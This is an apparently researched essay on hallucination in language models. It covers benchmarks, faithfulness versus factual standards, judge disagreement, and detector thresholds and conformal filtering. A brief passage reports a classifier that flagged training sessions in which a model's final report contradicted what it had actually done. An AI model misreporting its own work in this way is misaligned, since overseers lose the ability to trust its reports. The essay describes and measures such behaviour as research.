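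Developers can train models to recognize when they lack the content or tools a task requires. For gpt-5-thinking, released in August 2025, OpenAI removed important content from some requests, disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the images removed. OpenAI classed 87% of the older o3 model's answers as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. In a test with broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

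The 9% is hard to reconcile with the high rates on Phantom-0, which also tested GPT-5. The tests differ in their questions, in what they count as a failure and possibly in the model's settings. OpenAI had also trained its model on requests with missing images, so the CharXiv result may reflect how well the model learned to handle those requests more than how it behaves elsewhere.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests each question with the correct image, a blank one, and a real image of the same kind that belongs to a different question, such as another patient's scan. Before training, models gave unfounded answers to between 45% and 88% of the questions with a blank or wrong image. After training, they did so for between 3% and 18%. Training eliminated the errors on blank images, so the remaining errors all came from wrong images. The trained models also sometimes declined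 to answer when the image was correct.

Recent results for text are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes 500 prompts that refer to something missing, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or an unfilled slot in a template. In a second set of 500, the user asks the model to run code or read a file without giving it a tool to do so. The table shows how often each model avoided inventing a response.

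| Model | Missing reference | Unavailable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |

Mythos 5 invented a response to about 90 of the 500 prompts with missing references, three times as many as Mythos Preview. Anthropic connects this with Mythos 5's results on factual questions, where it tended to attempt an answer rather than decline. That tendency produced more correct answers when the model had the knowledge, but it is a fault when a document is missing, because the model's knowledge can't replace it.

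Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports significantly less "input hallucination" than in earlier models across about 4,100 simulated sessions. This broader measure covers inventing or seriously misreporting files, tool output, or what the user said earlier, so it includes distortions as well as missing sources. The scores are for comparing models and don't give an error rate. The model that ran the sessions and the one that judged them were both versions of Mythos 5.

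The same document covers cases where the source is the model's own record of its work. A classifier checked training sessions for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. The true rates are probably higher because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases.

Ordinary software can catch the simplest failures, such as a failed upload or an empty file, and stop the request before it reaches the model. The model still has to compare the request with what it received, because the software can't detect that a user attached last year's report by mistake.

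### How often current systems misreport their sources

Published error rates vary widely because tests count different things. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, asks models to summarise documents using only the information in them. Its own small checking model scores each summary for consistency with the document. A true addition, such as "nine Welsh hospitals", counts as an error if the document doesn't support it.

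By early 2025, the best models had error rates below 1% on Vectara's original set of short documents. In November 2025 the company introduced about 7,700 longer and more varied documents, and the rates rose. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all exceeded 10%. More capable models don't necessarily stay closer to a source, possibly because they add more background knowledge or draw more conclusions. Some of what the checker flags could be reasonable inference.

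*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test to pass, which gives models documents of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for long answers based only on them. Several judge models from different companies grade each answer, which reduces the risk that a judge favours its own developer's models. An answer fails if any of its claims lacks support. It also fails if it doesn't properly address the request, so a model can't pass by writing one safe sentence.

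The test therefore gives models lower scores than a count of individual claims would. Suppose an answer contains 15 claims and each has a 97% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The whole answer passes only 63% of the time (0.97<sup>15</sup>). Gemini 2.5 Flash could therefore have scored 69.9%, the figure given at the start, while getting the great majority of its claims right.

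*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined ordinary use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

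The 45% covers more than distortion, because the journalists also marked answers down for missing context and for presenting opinion as fact. An outdated answer may also report an old article faithfully. The 20% is closer to a rate of distortion, but it includes invented details and errors in the articles the assistants found. The assistants had to choose their own sources, whereas Vectara and FACTS Grounding supply the document. The broadcasters collected the answers in mid-2025, and all four assistants have since moved to newer models.

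## Telling a fabrication from a reasonable inference

Checking an answer against its source requires deciding how far a statement may go beyond the source's wording. A checker that allows no inference will reject correct arithmetic, but one that allows every plausible inference will accept guesses. Many disputed statements fall between these extremes, and specialists disagree about them even after careful reading.

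### Five statements from one source

The hospital text reports nine hospitals, 412 patients, and a fall in readmissions from 18% the year before to 15% the year after. The table shows how three readers might judge five statements based on it. The strict reader accepts only what must be true if the source is true. The ordinary reader accepts what most people would take from the text. The expert also knows how hospital statistics can mislead.

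| Statement | Strict reader | Ordinary reader | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Readmissions fell by three percentage points" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Readmissions fell by about a sixth" | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts for the rate, not the number |
| "The programme cut readmissions" | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |
| "The hospitals were in several cities" | Rejects | Could go either way | Rejects |
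| "Dr Helen Marsh led the programme" | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The three-point fall follows by subtraction and the sixth by division, since 3/18 = 1/6. An expert would still be careful with the sixth, because both percentages are probably rounded. The earlier rate could have been anywhere from 17.5% to 18.5% and the later one from 14.5% to 15.5%, so the relative fall could be as small as 11% or as large as 22%, although a sixth is the natural estimate. The figures are also rates, so the number of readmissions need not have fallen. If the hospitals treated 400 patients the year before and 500 the year after, readmissions rose from 72 to 75 while the rate fell by a sixth.

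"The programme cut readmissions" makes a causal claim from a before-and-after comparison. Ordinary readers often accept it, because a text that describes a programme and then gives before-and-after figures seems to present the change as the programme's result. An expert would ask what else changed. The second winter may have been milder, or the hospitals may have joined because they had just had an unusually bad year, in which case their rates would probably have improved anyway. The difference could also be due to chance. If there were 412 patients in each year, a gap of three points or more would appear about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

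The claim that the nine hospitals are in several cities is plausible, since that many hospitals are rarely all in one city, but a capital could easily contain them all. Even an expert who knows the claim is true should reject it, because the source doesn't support it, as with the "nine Welsh hospitals".

Even a weak inference has some basis in the source, which a fabrication lacks. Learning that there were nine hospitals makes it more likely that they were in several cities. It is also fair to infer that somebody led the programme, because programmes normally have leaders. But nothing in the source favours the name Helen Marsh over any other, so nobody should accept the claim that Dr Marsh led it.

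### Entailment, attribution and truth

The strict reader applies strict entailment, accepting a statement only if it must be true whenever the source is true. The looser definition quoted at the start accepts statements that are "most likely true", so it could allow the causal claim.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) bases a different standard on ordinary speech. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic listener would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must first make sense by itself, so in the paper's example "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A source that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports this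 statement, although it never states his age.

The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" doesn't specify how strict the test should be. "According to the report, readmissions fell by about a sixth" sounds right to almost anyone, while "According to the report, the programme cut readmissions" sounds right only to a listener who accepts a lower level of confidence. Rashkin and colleagues give a hard case in which a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and a model states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the versions shown in cinemas.

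Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators strict instructions to make no assumptions beyond the text, and to reject an output that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. They also hid the source while annotators decided whether the output made sense, because people who can see the source tend to fill gaps in the output without noticing.

Attributing a claim to a source doesn't show that the source is right, so truth is a separate standard. An invented detail can meet that standard by chance. If a model guessed that Dr Helen Marsh led the programme, and she had, its answer would be true. But the model would have had no basis for the name, so its next guess would probably be wrong.

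### A formula for the disputed case

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote faithfulness and factual correctness as two formulas. They studied short factual questions for which a dataset supplies a reference answer *R*. Each formula gives an answer *a* the value 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't:

*y*<sub>faith</sub>(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *R* fails to support at least one claim in *a*

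*y*<sub>fact</sub>(*a*, *R*) = 1 if *R* contradicts at least one claim in *a*, or if at least one specific, checkable claim in *a* is false

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris".

| Answer | *y*<sub>faith</sub> | *y*<sub>fact</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 |

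The formulas disagree only about the last answer, which is correct and adds something true that the reference doesn't contain.

With the hospital text as the reference, the faithfulness formula counts the causal claim "The programme cut readmissions", the several cities and Dr Marsh as hallucinations. The factual formula counts the cities and Dr Marsh only if the claims are false. It may never count the causal claim, because it covers specific details such as names, dates and numbers, and a causal claim may not qualify as one. The factual formula could therefore miss the statement an expert would most want to challenge.

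### How judges apply the two standards

Valjakka and colleagues then tested automatic judges to see which standard they follow. They had three small open models answer the same 300 questions, drawn from three datasets, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled all the answers by the factual standard, searching the web or Wikipedia when the reference answer wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (90.3%).

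Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The annotators' kappa was 0.808, which implies that two people labelling at random, at the same rates as the annotators, would have agreed about half the time. Agreement was lowest, at 85.9%, on questions written to elicit common misconceptions.

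Seven judge models graded the same answers under different instructions. Under the faithfulness instruction, a hallucination was any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and judges were not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual instruction, judges were to accept correct additions, since a detail can be absent from the reference without contradicting it. The main annotator labeled 499 answers as sound and 401 as containing a hallucination. For four of the judges, the table shows how many sound answers they flagged, followed by how many hallucinated answers they missed.

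| Judge | Faithfulness instruction: flagged / missed | Factual instruction: flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 / 4 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 / 15 | 58 / 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 / 43 | 54 / 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 / 108 | 26 / 260 |

Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the sound answers. Changing the instruction cut this to 15%. An entailment model that compared each answer with the reference flagged 94% (468 of 499).

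Two further experiments suggest that the standard itself is the cause. Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a more structured version of the faithfulness instruction and a shorter version of the factual one, but neither change made a detectable difference. They also removed the additions from answers they had tested under the faithfulness instruction, which lowered the share of sound answers flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%.

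GPT-5.4 was told to flag anything the reference didn't support, and it apparently did so, so these results don't show that it is a poor judge. Claude may have come closer to the human labels because it applied the same instruction less literally. Nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, so the experiment can't show which model would judge it better. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right goal for summaries and for answers based on supplied documents, but they object to tests that are meant to measure truth and use labels that measure something else.

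Some well-known results may have this problem. Valjakka and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues, when testing semantic entropy on sentence-length answers, had GPT-4 judge whether each answer meant the same as the expected one but did not separately check whether it was true. A correct answer with an extra true detail could therefore have counted as an error.

A clear standard isn't enough if the judge model is weak. Given the factual instruction, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers, although it had passed a simple test of whether it could follow the rule.

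### "Strongly implied" or fully substantiated

Checkers that compare a claim with a document also work from different instructions, sometimes within the same study. Si and colleagues told their checker, FaithLens, to call a claim consistent only if the document substantiates all the information in it. They gave the general models they compared with FaithLens an instruction adapted from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025). Under that instruction, a statement needs no explicit support but "should be strongly implied" by the document.

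Under either instruction, a judge should accept the three-point fall and the sixth and reject Dr Marsh, although a judge that looks for matching words might reject the sixth under the stricter instruction. The verdict on the causal claim is the most likely to change between instructions. A judge looking for strong implication may well accept it, since the text mentions a programme and then an improvement, but one looking for full substantiation should reject it, because the document gives no information about causes. The claim about several cities fails the stricter test and should probably fail the looser one too, unless the judge treats "likely" as "strongly implied".

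A summary consisting of these five statements would therefore have 40% of its claims supported under the stricter instruction and 60% under the looser one, or 80% with a very generous judge. These differences are far larger than the 0.3 points by which FaithLens beat GPT-5.2. Part of that lead could come from the difference in instructions, although training on labelled examples probably shaped FaithLens's standard more than the wording did.

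### Where careful readers disagree

Seo and colleagues also looked for disputed cases in the tests used to compare such checkers. They collected 1,749 statements, each with a document, from 14 existing tests. Language models picked out 344 cases in which a model had disagreed with the official label and given reasons that seemed sound. The researchers read these by hand. They decided that the official label was wrong in 117 cases and the model was wrong in 68, and that the other 159 were ambiguous. They sorted the ambiguous cases by main cause:

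- **Context (38%):** the document gives incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname when the statement gives a full name.
- **Language (30%):** a word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning.
- **Knowledge (20%):** the reader needs a fact from elsewhere, such as that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.
- **Numbers (10%):** the verdict depends on how much rounding is acceptable.

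The remaining cases fitted none of these groups. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck, a small specialised model, from second to fifth among the nine checkers. The two best general models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear cases but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

The share of ambiguous cases in the original tests could be quite different from the 9.1% found here. Seo and colleagues had already used a model to discard about 42% of the statements because they seemed ambiguous or impossible to verify. They also never read most of the remaining cases themselves.

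In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether such disagreements are just mistakes by having 50 people judge each pair of sentences on a graded scale. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that they gathered about 19,840 judgements and found that the disagreements were reproducible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that the judgements included a substantial second group in about 20% of the examples Pavlick and Kwiatkowski inspected. An average hides such a split. If half the readers rate a statement at 90 out of 100 and half rate it at 10, the average is 50, even though nobody gave that rating.

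*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that many of these disagreements come from legitimate differences in interpretation. It proposes writing out each reading of an ambiguous sentence and judging the readings separately. "Readmissions fell by about a sixth" would become one statement about the readmission rate, which the source supports, and another about the number of readmissions, which it doesn't. This would help less with "The programme cut readmissions", because readers mostly agree on what that sentence means but disagree about how much evidence it needs.

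Specialists disagree too. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues gave 11 annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. The annotators could label a passage "benign" if it was a welcome addition, or "questionable" if its classification might depend on who was judging. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.679 when they only had to separate unwanted errors from everything consistent or benign, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third category. Before they discussed their labels, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

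The treatment of borderline cases also affected how models ranked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries and ranked fourth of ten when only those errors counted. When questionable and benign passages also counted, the figure rose to 84% and the model tied for seventh. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult summaries, but the change in rank shows that a model can lose several places for additions that readers might welcome.

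### True additions that the source doesn't support

In *RAGTruth*, Niu and colleagues counted details that were missing from the source as hallucinations even when they might be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the source leaves unnamed, or a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. Their reasons were that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and that systems that answer from documents usually instruct the model to add no facts of its own. They also labeled these details "implicit true" so that people with other needs could choose not to count them as errors.

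Niu and colleagues used another label for missing data. Some of the restaurant records had empty fields, and models often treat an empty field as "no". If the WiFi field is blank, for instance, a model might write that the restaurant has no WiFi. A blank can also mean that nobody filled in the field, so this inference can be wrong even if it seems reasonable. The researchers treated such statements as invention.

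*RAGTruth*'s annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers, but only 78.8% of the time on the exact words at fault. The first figure is much higher than I would expect from *FaithBench*'s results, probably because *RAGTruth* contains many clear cases and *FaithBench* leaves out most such cases.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argue for keeping some additions. They found that much of the material that readers can't infer from the source is true and can give useful background. This seems to conflict with the finding of Maynez and colleagues that over 90% of models' additions were false. Part of the gap may exist because Cao and colleagues looked at entities, while Maynez and colleagues looked at unsupported wording of any kind.

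Cao and colleagues also tried to sort the true additions from the false ones automatically. They compared two estimates of how likely each entity was, one from a general language model and one from a model with further training. When they used the result as a training reward, summaries became more factual without copying more of the source's wording. So a developer can reduce false additions without banning all additions. But a probability-based method still relies on what the models have learned, and gives the reader no source to consult.

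### Giving statements a grade

More labels can capture differences that a yes-or-no label hides. *X-PARADE* (2023) compares paragraphs in different languages and marks each part of one as "same", "new" or "inferable" from the other. Its annotators accepted that a Spanish phrase meaning "the last decades of life" implies "the end of the human life cycle". For the hospital text, "a sixth" would be inferable and "Dr Helen Marsh" would be new.

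The middle label was hard to apply. Some annotators could infer a passage that others had marked as new, and some inferences were so direct that annotators marked them as the same. The researchers suggest counting a passage as inferable if any annotator found an inference. This rule allows for the chance that one careful reader may notice a connection others miss, but it also lets the most imaginative reader decide. Under it, "The programme cut readmissions" would almost certainly count as inferable.

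Even well-designed grades can be lost when other researchers reuse the data. *RAGTruth* grades subtle additions, such as inferred details and common assumptions, separately from evident ones. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) merges all the grades and counts an answer as hallucinated if annotators marked any passage in it. An answer that adds "The programme cut readmissions" then gets the same label as one that invents Dr Marsh. The researchers merged the grades because their detector scores whole answers, and they acknowledge that the merged label discards severity.

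A working system also has to turn grades into a decision, because it either shows a detail or withholds it. Grades let different users choose different cutoffs, but only if the published results keep the grades separate, as Bao and colleagues' results do.

### Asking for the steps

Another remedy is to ask the model, or its checker, to write out every step from the source to the statement. This works well on the hospital example:

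- **"Fell by about a sixth":** 18 − 15 = 3, and 3/18 = 1/6. Both steps use only figures from the source.
- **"The programme cut readmissions":** the rate fell after the programme began, and nothing else would have lowered it. The source doesn't support the second step.
- **"In several cities":** there were nine hospitals, and nine hospitals seldom share a city. The second step is general knowledge and only probable.
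- **"Dr Helen Marsh led it":** no series of steps leads from the source to the name.

The steps are more useful than a score because they show what a reader would have to believe to accept each statement. But people disagree about steps too. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, two annotators read the model's reasoning in each of the 344 selected cases and judged whether it was correct and whether anything in the case was debatable. Their agreement was only 52.4%. It would probably have been higher on ordinary cases, but those seldom need the steps.

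Writing out its reasoning doesn't always make a checker more accurate. Seo and colleagues found that their trained checker did about equally well with and without written reasoning, although the reasoning made its mistakes easier to find. But Si and colleagues found a clear benefit. Early in training, a version of FaithLens that learned from both reasoning and short explanations scored 82.6, and one that learned from the explanations alone scored 75.8.

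A model can also invent a step in its argument. To justify the causal claim, it might write that "no other changes took place at the hospitals during the period", which sounds as if it came from the source but has no basis in it. A checker therefore has to compare every step with the source, not just check that the argument makes sense. Longer arguments are also less certain, because every step has to be right.

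### Letting the task set the standard

Which inferences are acceptable also depends on what the reader will do with the answer. A lawyer summarising the hospital text for a court case needs strict entailment, because the other side may challenge every sentence. A manager brainstorming about why readmissions fell can use much looser statements. "The programme may have cut readmissions" is a hypothesis worth testing, and the guess about several cities might prompt a question about regional differences. A fabricated detail such as Dr Marsh is useful to neither of them, and would be acceptable only if the user had asked for fiction.

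A model often doesn't know what its answer is for. "Summarise this" could come from the lawyer, the manager or a student. People also reuse answers. The manager might paste a line from the brainstorm into a funding application, where readers can't tell it began as a guess. Using the strict standard whenever the purpose is unclear would prevent this, but it would also withhold inferences that many users would welcome.

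A flexible standard also makes scores easier to manipulate. A company that measured its model under the looser instruction could report 60% of the five statements as supported, while a competitor reported 40% for identical text. Such differences may already arise by accident, since Seo and colleagues suspect that existing tests label ambiguous cases in slightly different ways. Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating which standard each test uses and checking its automatic judge against a small set of human labels made by that standard. This would make results easier to compare, though it wouldn't settle which standard suits a particular user.

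### Marking an inference as an inference

A model can also keep an inference and label it as one. For example, "Readmissions fell after the programme began, which may mean that it helped" separates what the source reports from what the writer concludes. This still gives ordinary readers the idea while leaving experts less to object to.

Hedged wording can also make an invention look like a reasonable inference. "The programme's leader was possibly Dr Helen Marsh" sounds cautious, but the name is still invented if the model has no evidence for it. OpenAI's ranking rightly puts a hedged wrong answer below no answer. A model should mark a statement as an inference only if it can give the basis for it.

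Too many markers would also make an answer tiresome, and readers would learn to ignore them. Readers don't need a warning that "three percentage points" is a calculation. A sensible compromise is to mark only inferences that depend on something the source doesn't contain, and to say what that is so the reader can check it, as in "If nothing else changed between the two years, the programme cut readmissions." However, the annotators for *X-PARADE* sometimes marked a direct inference as a restatement, and a model that makes the same mistake would leave out the warning.

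Even an inference that is clearly marked as one may lose that marking later. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models summarising research often turned limited findings into general ones. If someone asks a model to shorten the hospital summary, it could easily drop the condition that nothing else had changed, and the next reader would learn only that the programme reduced readmissions.

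## What a system does once a detail is flagged

When a detector flags "Dr Helen Marsh", the system can leave the name in place with a warning, remove it, replace it or withhold the whole answer. The right choice depends on how often the detector's flags are correct and how much harm it does to act on a wrong one.

### Six possible actions

Suppose a model summarises the hospital text and writes "Dr Helen Marsh led the programme, and readmissions fell to 13%", and a detector flags both the name and the figure. The table lists what the system can do next, from mildest to most severe.

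| Action | What the reader gets | When the system can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | The same sentence, with the name and figure underlined | While the model is writing |
| Hedge | "Possibly led by Dr Helen Marsh" | Before the sentence appears on screen |
| Delete | A summary without either detail | After the sentence, or sometimes the whole answer, is complete |
| Look up and rewrite | "Readmissions fell to 15%" | After a sentence, if the source is at hand |
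| Regenerate | A new summary | Usually after the whole answer is complete |
| Refuse | No summary | At any point |

Marking suits detection during writing because software can underline a name already on the screen. The reader loses nothing if the flag is wrong, but may ignore a correct flag. Hedging suits a detail the model has some basis for, not an invented name.

Deletion can damage the surrounding text. If the next sentence begins "She had previously run a clinic", removing the mention of Dr Marsh leaves "She" with no one to refer to. The system also has to hold text back until the check is complete, because a reader who has already seen a name can still remember it after it is deleted.

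Rewriting works best for distortions such as the 13%. For Dr Marsh, a search might find the programme's real leader, but if it doesn't, the system has to delete the name. The rewriting model can also introduce new errors, so the system should check the rewritten text too.

Regenerating a flagged answer may produce a sound one, but it doesn't make the detector more reliable. Suppose half of a model's attempts contain an invention, and the detector catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Of every 100 attempts, 15 faulty and 45 sound ones pass, so a quarter of the answers that users see are faulty. If the attempts are independent, that share stays the same however often the system retries. The system also needs a limit on attempts, because it could retry indefinitely if the detector wrongly flags a fact that every good summary will include, such as "412 patients".

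Refusing to answer keeps the invented detail from the user but also withholds everything the model got right. In the SimpleQA experiment by Obeso and colleagues, stopping answers partway through lost about half of the correct answers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Consider 1,000 entities, of which 50 are invented. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, close to the best probe's performance on long answers, flags 35 of the inventions and 95 of the 950 correct entities. Only 35 of its 130 flags, or 27%, are right. In general, if a share *π* of entities is invented, the share of flags that are right is

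*πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*),

where *R* is the recall and *F* the false positive rate. The table shows how the same detector does when half the entities are invented.

| Result per 1,000 entities | 50 invented | 500 invented |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 35 | 350 |
| Wrong flags | 95 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 87.5% |
| Inventions among unflagged entities | 15 of 870 (1.7%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

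Now suppose the 1,000 entities are spread across 50 answers of 20 entities each, and the system refuses any answer that contains a flag. If 5% of entities are invented, and errors and flags occur independently, about 18 answers contain no invention. Each of these has only a 12% chance of avoiding a flag (0.9<sup>20</sup>), so the system refuses about 16 of them. In total, it refuses about 47 answers and releases three, one of which still contains an invention.

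When half the entities are invented, almost every 20-entity answer contains an error, so refusing to answer rarely withholds a correct one. Deleting only the flagged details would leave a text in which a quarter of the entities are invented. Refusal is the better choice in this case because the flags are more often right, and the unflagged text less trustworthy, than when fewer entities are invented.

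Real errors tend to cluster in answers on obscure subjects, so the exact numbers will differ. A system could therefore refuse only when it flags a large share of an answer, and otherwise mark or delete the flagged details.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

If a detector gives a reliable probability *q* that a detail is invented, the operator can decide when to withhold it by the same reasoning as for the penalty in training. If a missed invention costs *M* and a needless refusal costs *N*, withholding the detail is cheaper on average when

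*q* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

If a missed invention does nine times as much harm as a needless refusal, the system should withhold any detail with more than a 10% chance of being invented.

A false alarm does less harm when the action is milder, so one system can use several thresholds. It might underline a name that has a 10% chance of being wrong, but delete it only if the chance reaches 50%.

Most detectors' scores aren't reliable probabilities, so the operator can try different thresholds on labelled answers and add up the harm from the errors at each one. Suppose a lower threshold gives the 70% recall and 10% false positive rate used above, while a higher one gives 40% and 1%. With 50 inventions among 1,000 entities, the lower threshold misses 15 and wrongly flags 95, while the higher one misses 30 and wrongly flags about 10. The lower threshold is better only if a miss does more than 5.7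 times as much harm as a false alarm. With 500 inventions, it is better whenever a miss does more than 0.3 times as much harm. A threshold chosen on one mix of questions may therefore be wrong for another.

### When reasoning makes a judge less useful

An operator who can tolerate few false alarms might require a false positive rate of 1%. Reasoning usually improves accuracy, but Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that a judge model often does worse at that setting when it reasons before giving its verdict.

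They used HaluBench, which combines six datasets of questions, source passages and answers. Each judge decided whether an answer was faithful to its passage, once with written reasoning and once without. The researchers took the judge's score from the probabilities it gave to the words "PASS" and "FAIL". They measured accuracy at the ordinary 50% cut-off, then tightened the cut-off until the judge wrongly flagged at most 1% or 5% of the faithful answers. The table gives results without reasoning, then with it.

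| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Recall at 1% false positives (%) | Recall at 5% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx-8B, trained to detect hallucinations | 71.9 → 83.0 | 46.5 → 35.4 | 59.0 → 60.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4 → 85.8 | 51.8 → 39.2 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 81.4 → 85.0 | 51.3 → 35.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 |
| K2-Think | 83.1 → 85.7 | 54.4 → 53.3 | 69.6 → 68.2 |

If 50 of 1,000 answers were unfaithful, QwQ-32B at the 1% setting would catch about 26 of them without reasoning and 20 with reasoning, and would raise up to about ten false alarms in either case. At its ordinary cut-off with reasoning, it would catch 41 but raise about 98 false alarms.

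Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. As a judge reasons, its probabilities move towards 0 or 1, even when its verdict is wrong. In a related test of whether messages were safe, a model gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised this to 99% as it reasoned. Once some faithful answers score as high as the worst unfaithful ones, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the faithful answers also misses many of the unfaithful ones.

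The size of the effect depends on the dataset. The averages weight each dataset by its size, and much of QwQ-32B's loss comes from the largest, HaluEval. If all six datasets are weighted equally, QwQ-32B's recall at the 1% setting is about 30% without reasoning and 29% with it. On CovidQA, reasoning raised its recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. But Lynx-8B did worse with reasoning on all six datasets, so the loss isn't confined to HaluEval.

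Averaging QwQ-32B's scores with and without reasoning gave a recall of 79.2% on CovidQA, better than either mode alone, and generally kept the advantages of both, but it requires running the judge twice. Asking a judge to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked much worse. In the safety tests at the 1% setting, QwQ-32B's stated confidence without reasoning caught nothing on five of nine datasets, probably because the model used too few different numbers to allow a fine threshold. The weakness of stated confidence is a problem for customers of commercial models that return only text.

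### Deleting claims until a target is met

Some operators would rather state an acceptable error rate than put a price on each mistake. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to turn that rate into a rule for deleting claims. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from labelled examples and needs no assumption that the scores are accurate. For an acceptable error rate *α*, it works as follows:

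1. Have the model answer *n* prompts like those it will face in use, and split the answers into claims.
2. Score the model's confidence in each claim, and have people label the claims as correct or incorrect.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes every incorrect claim and stays safe if raised.
4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and choose number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
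5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below the chosen threshold and join the rest into a text.

Suppose a summary of the hospital text contains "nine hospitals" with a confidence of 0.9, "fell to 13%" with 0.6, "412 patients" with 0.5 and "Dr Helen Marsh" with 0.3. The summary's threshold in step 3 is just above 0.6, which also removes the correct figure of 412. With nine such labelled answers and an acceptable error rate of 20%, the method uses the eighth-lowest of their thresholds, because (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8.

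The guarantee is that

1 − *α* ≤ P(every remaining claim is correct) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

The guarantee requires the new prompt and the labelled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as when someone draws them all at random from the same pool. The new answer's safe threshold is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks in the example, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. Both bounds also assume that joining the claims neither adds nor removes any. Poor confidence scores don't break the guarantee, but they make the method delete more correct claims.

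Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, labelling its answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand. They scored each claim by counting how many of five other answers to the same prompt contained it. Only about a quarter of the biographies were error-free at first, and deleting around half of the claims raised this share to about 80%. On ordinary factual questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points.

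An answer can meet this standard and still mislead. When asked about "John Estes", GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information. The filtered answer described only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. Its claims were correct, but a reader asking about someone else would no longer see that the name was ambiguous. An empty answer also counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that users learn anything.

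The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so a system with an 80% target could be right 95% of the time about famous people and 65% of the time about obscure ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees across groups of prompts.

### Later versions of the guarantee

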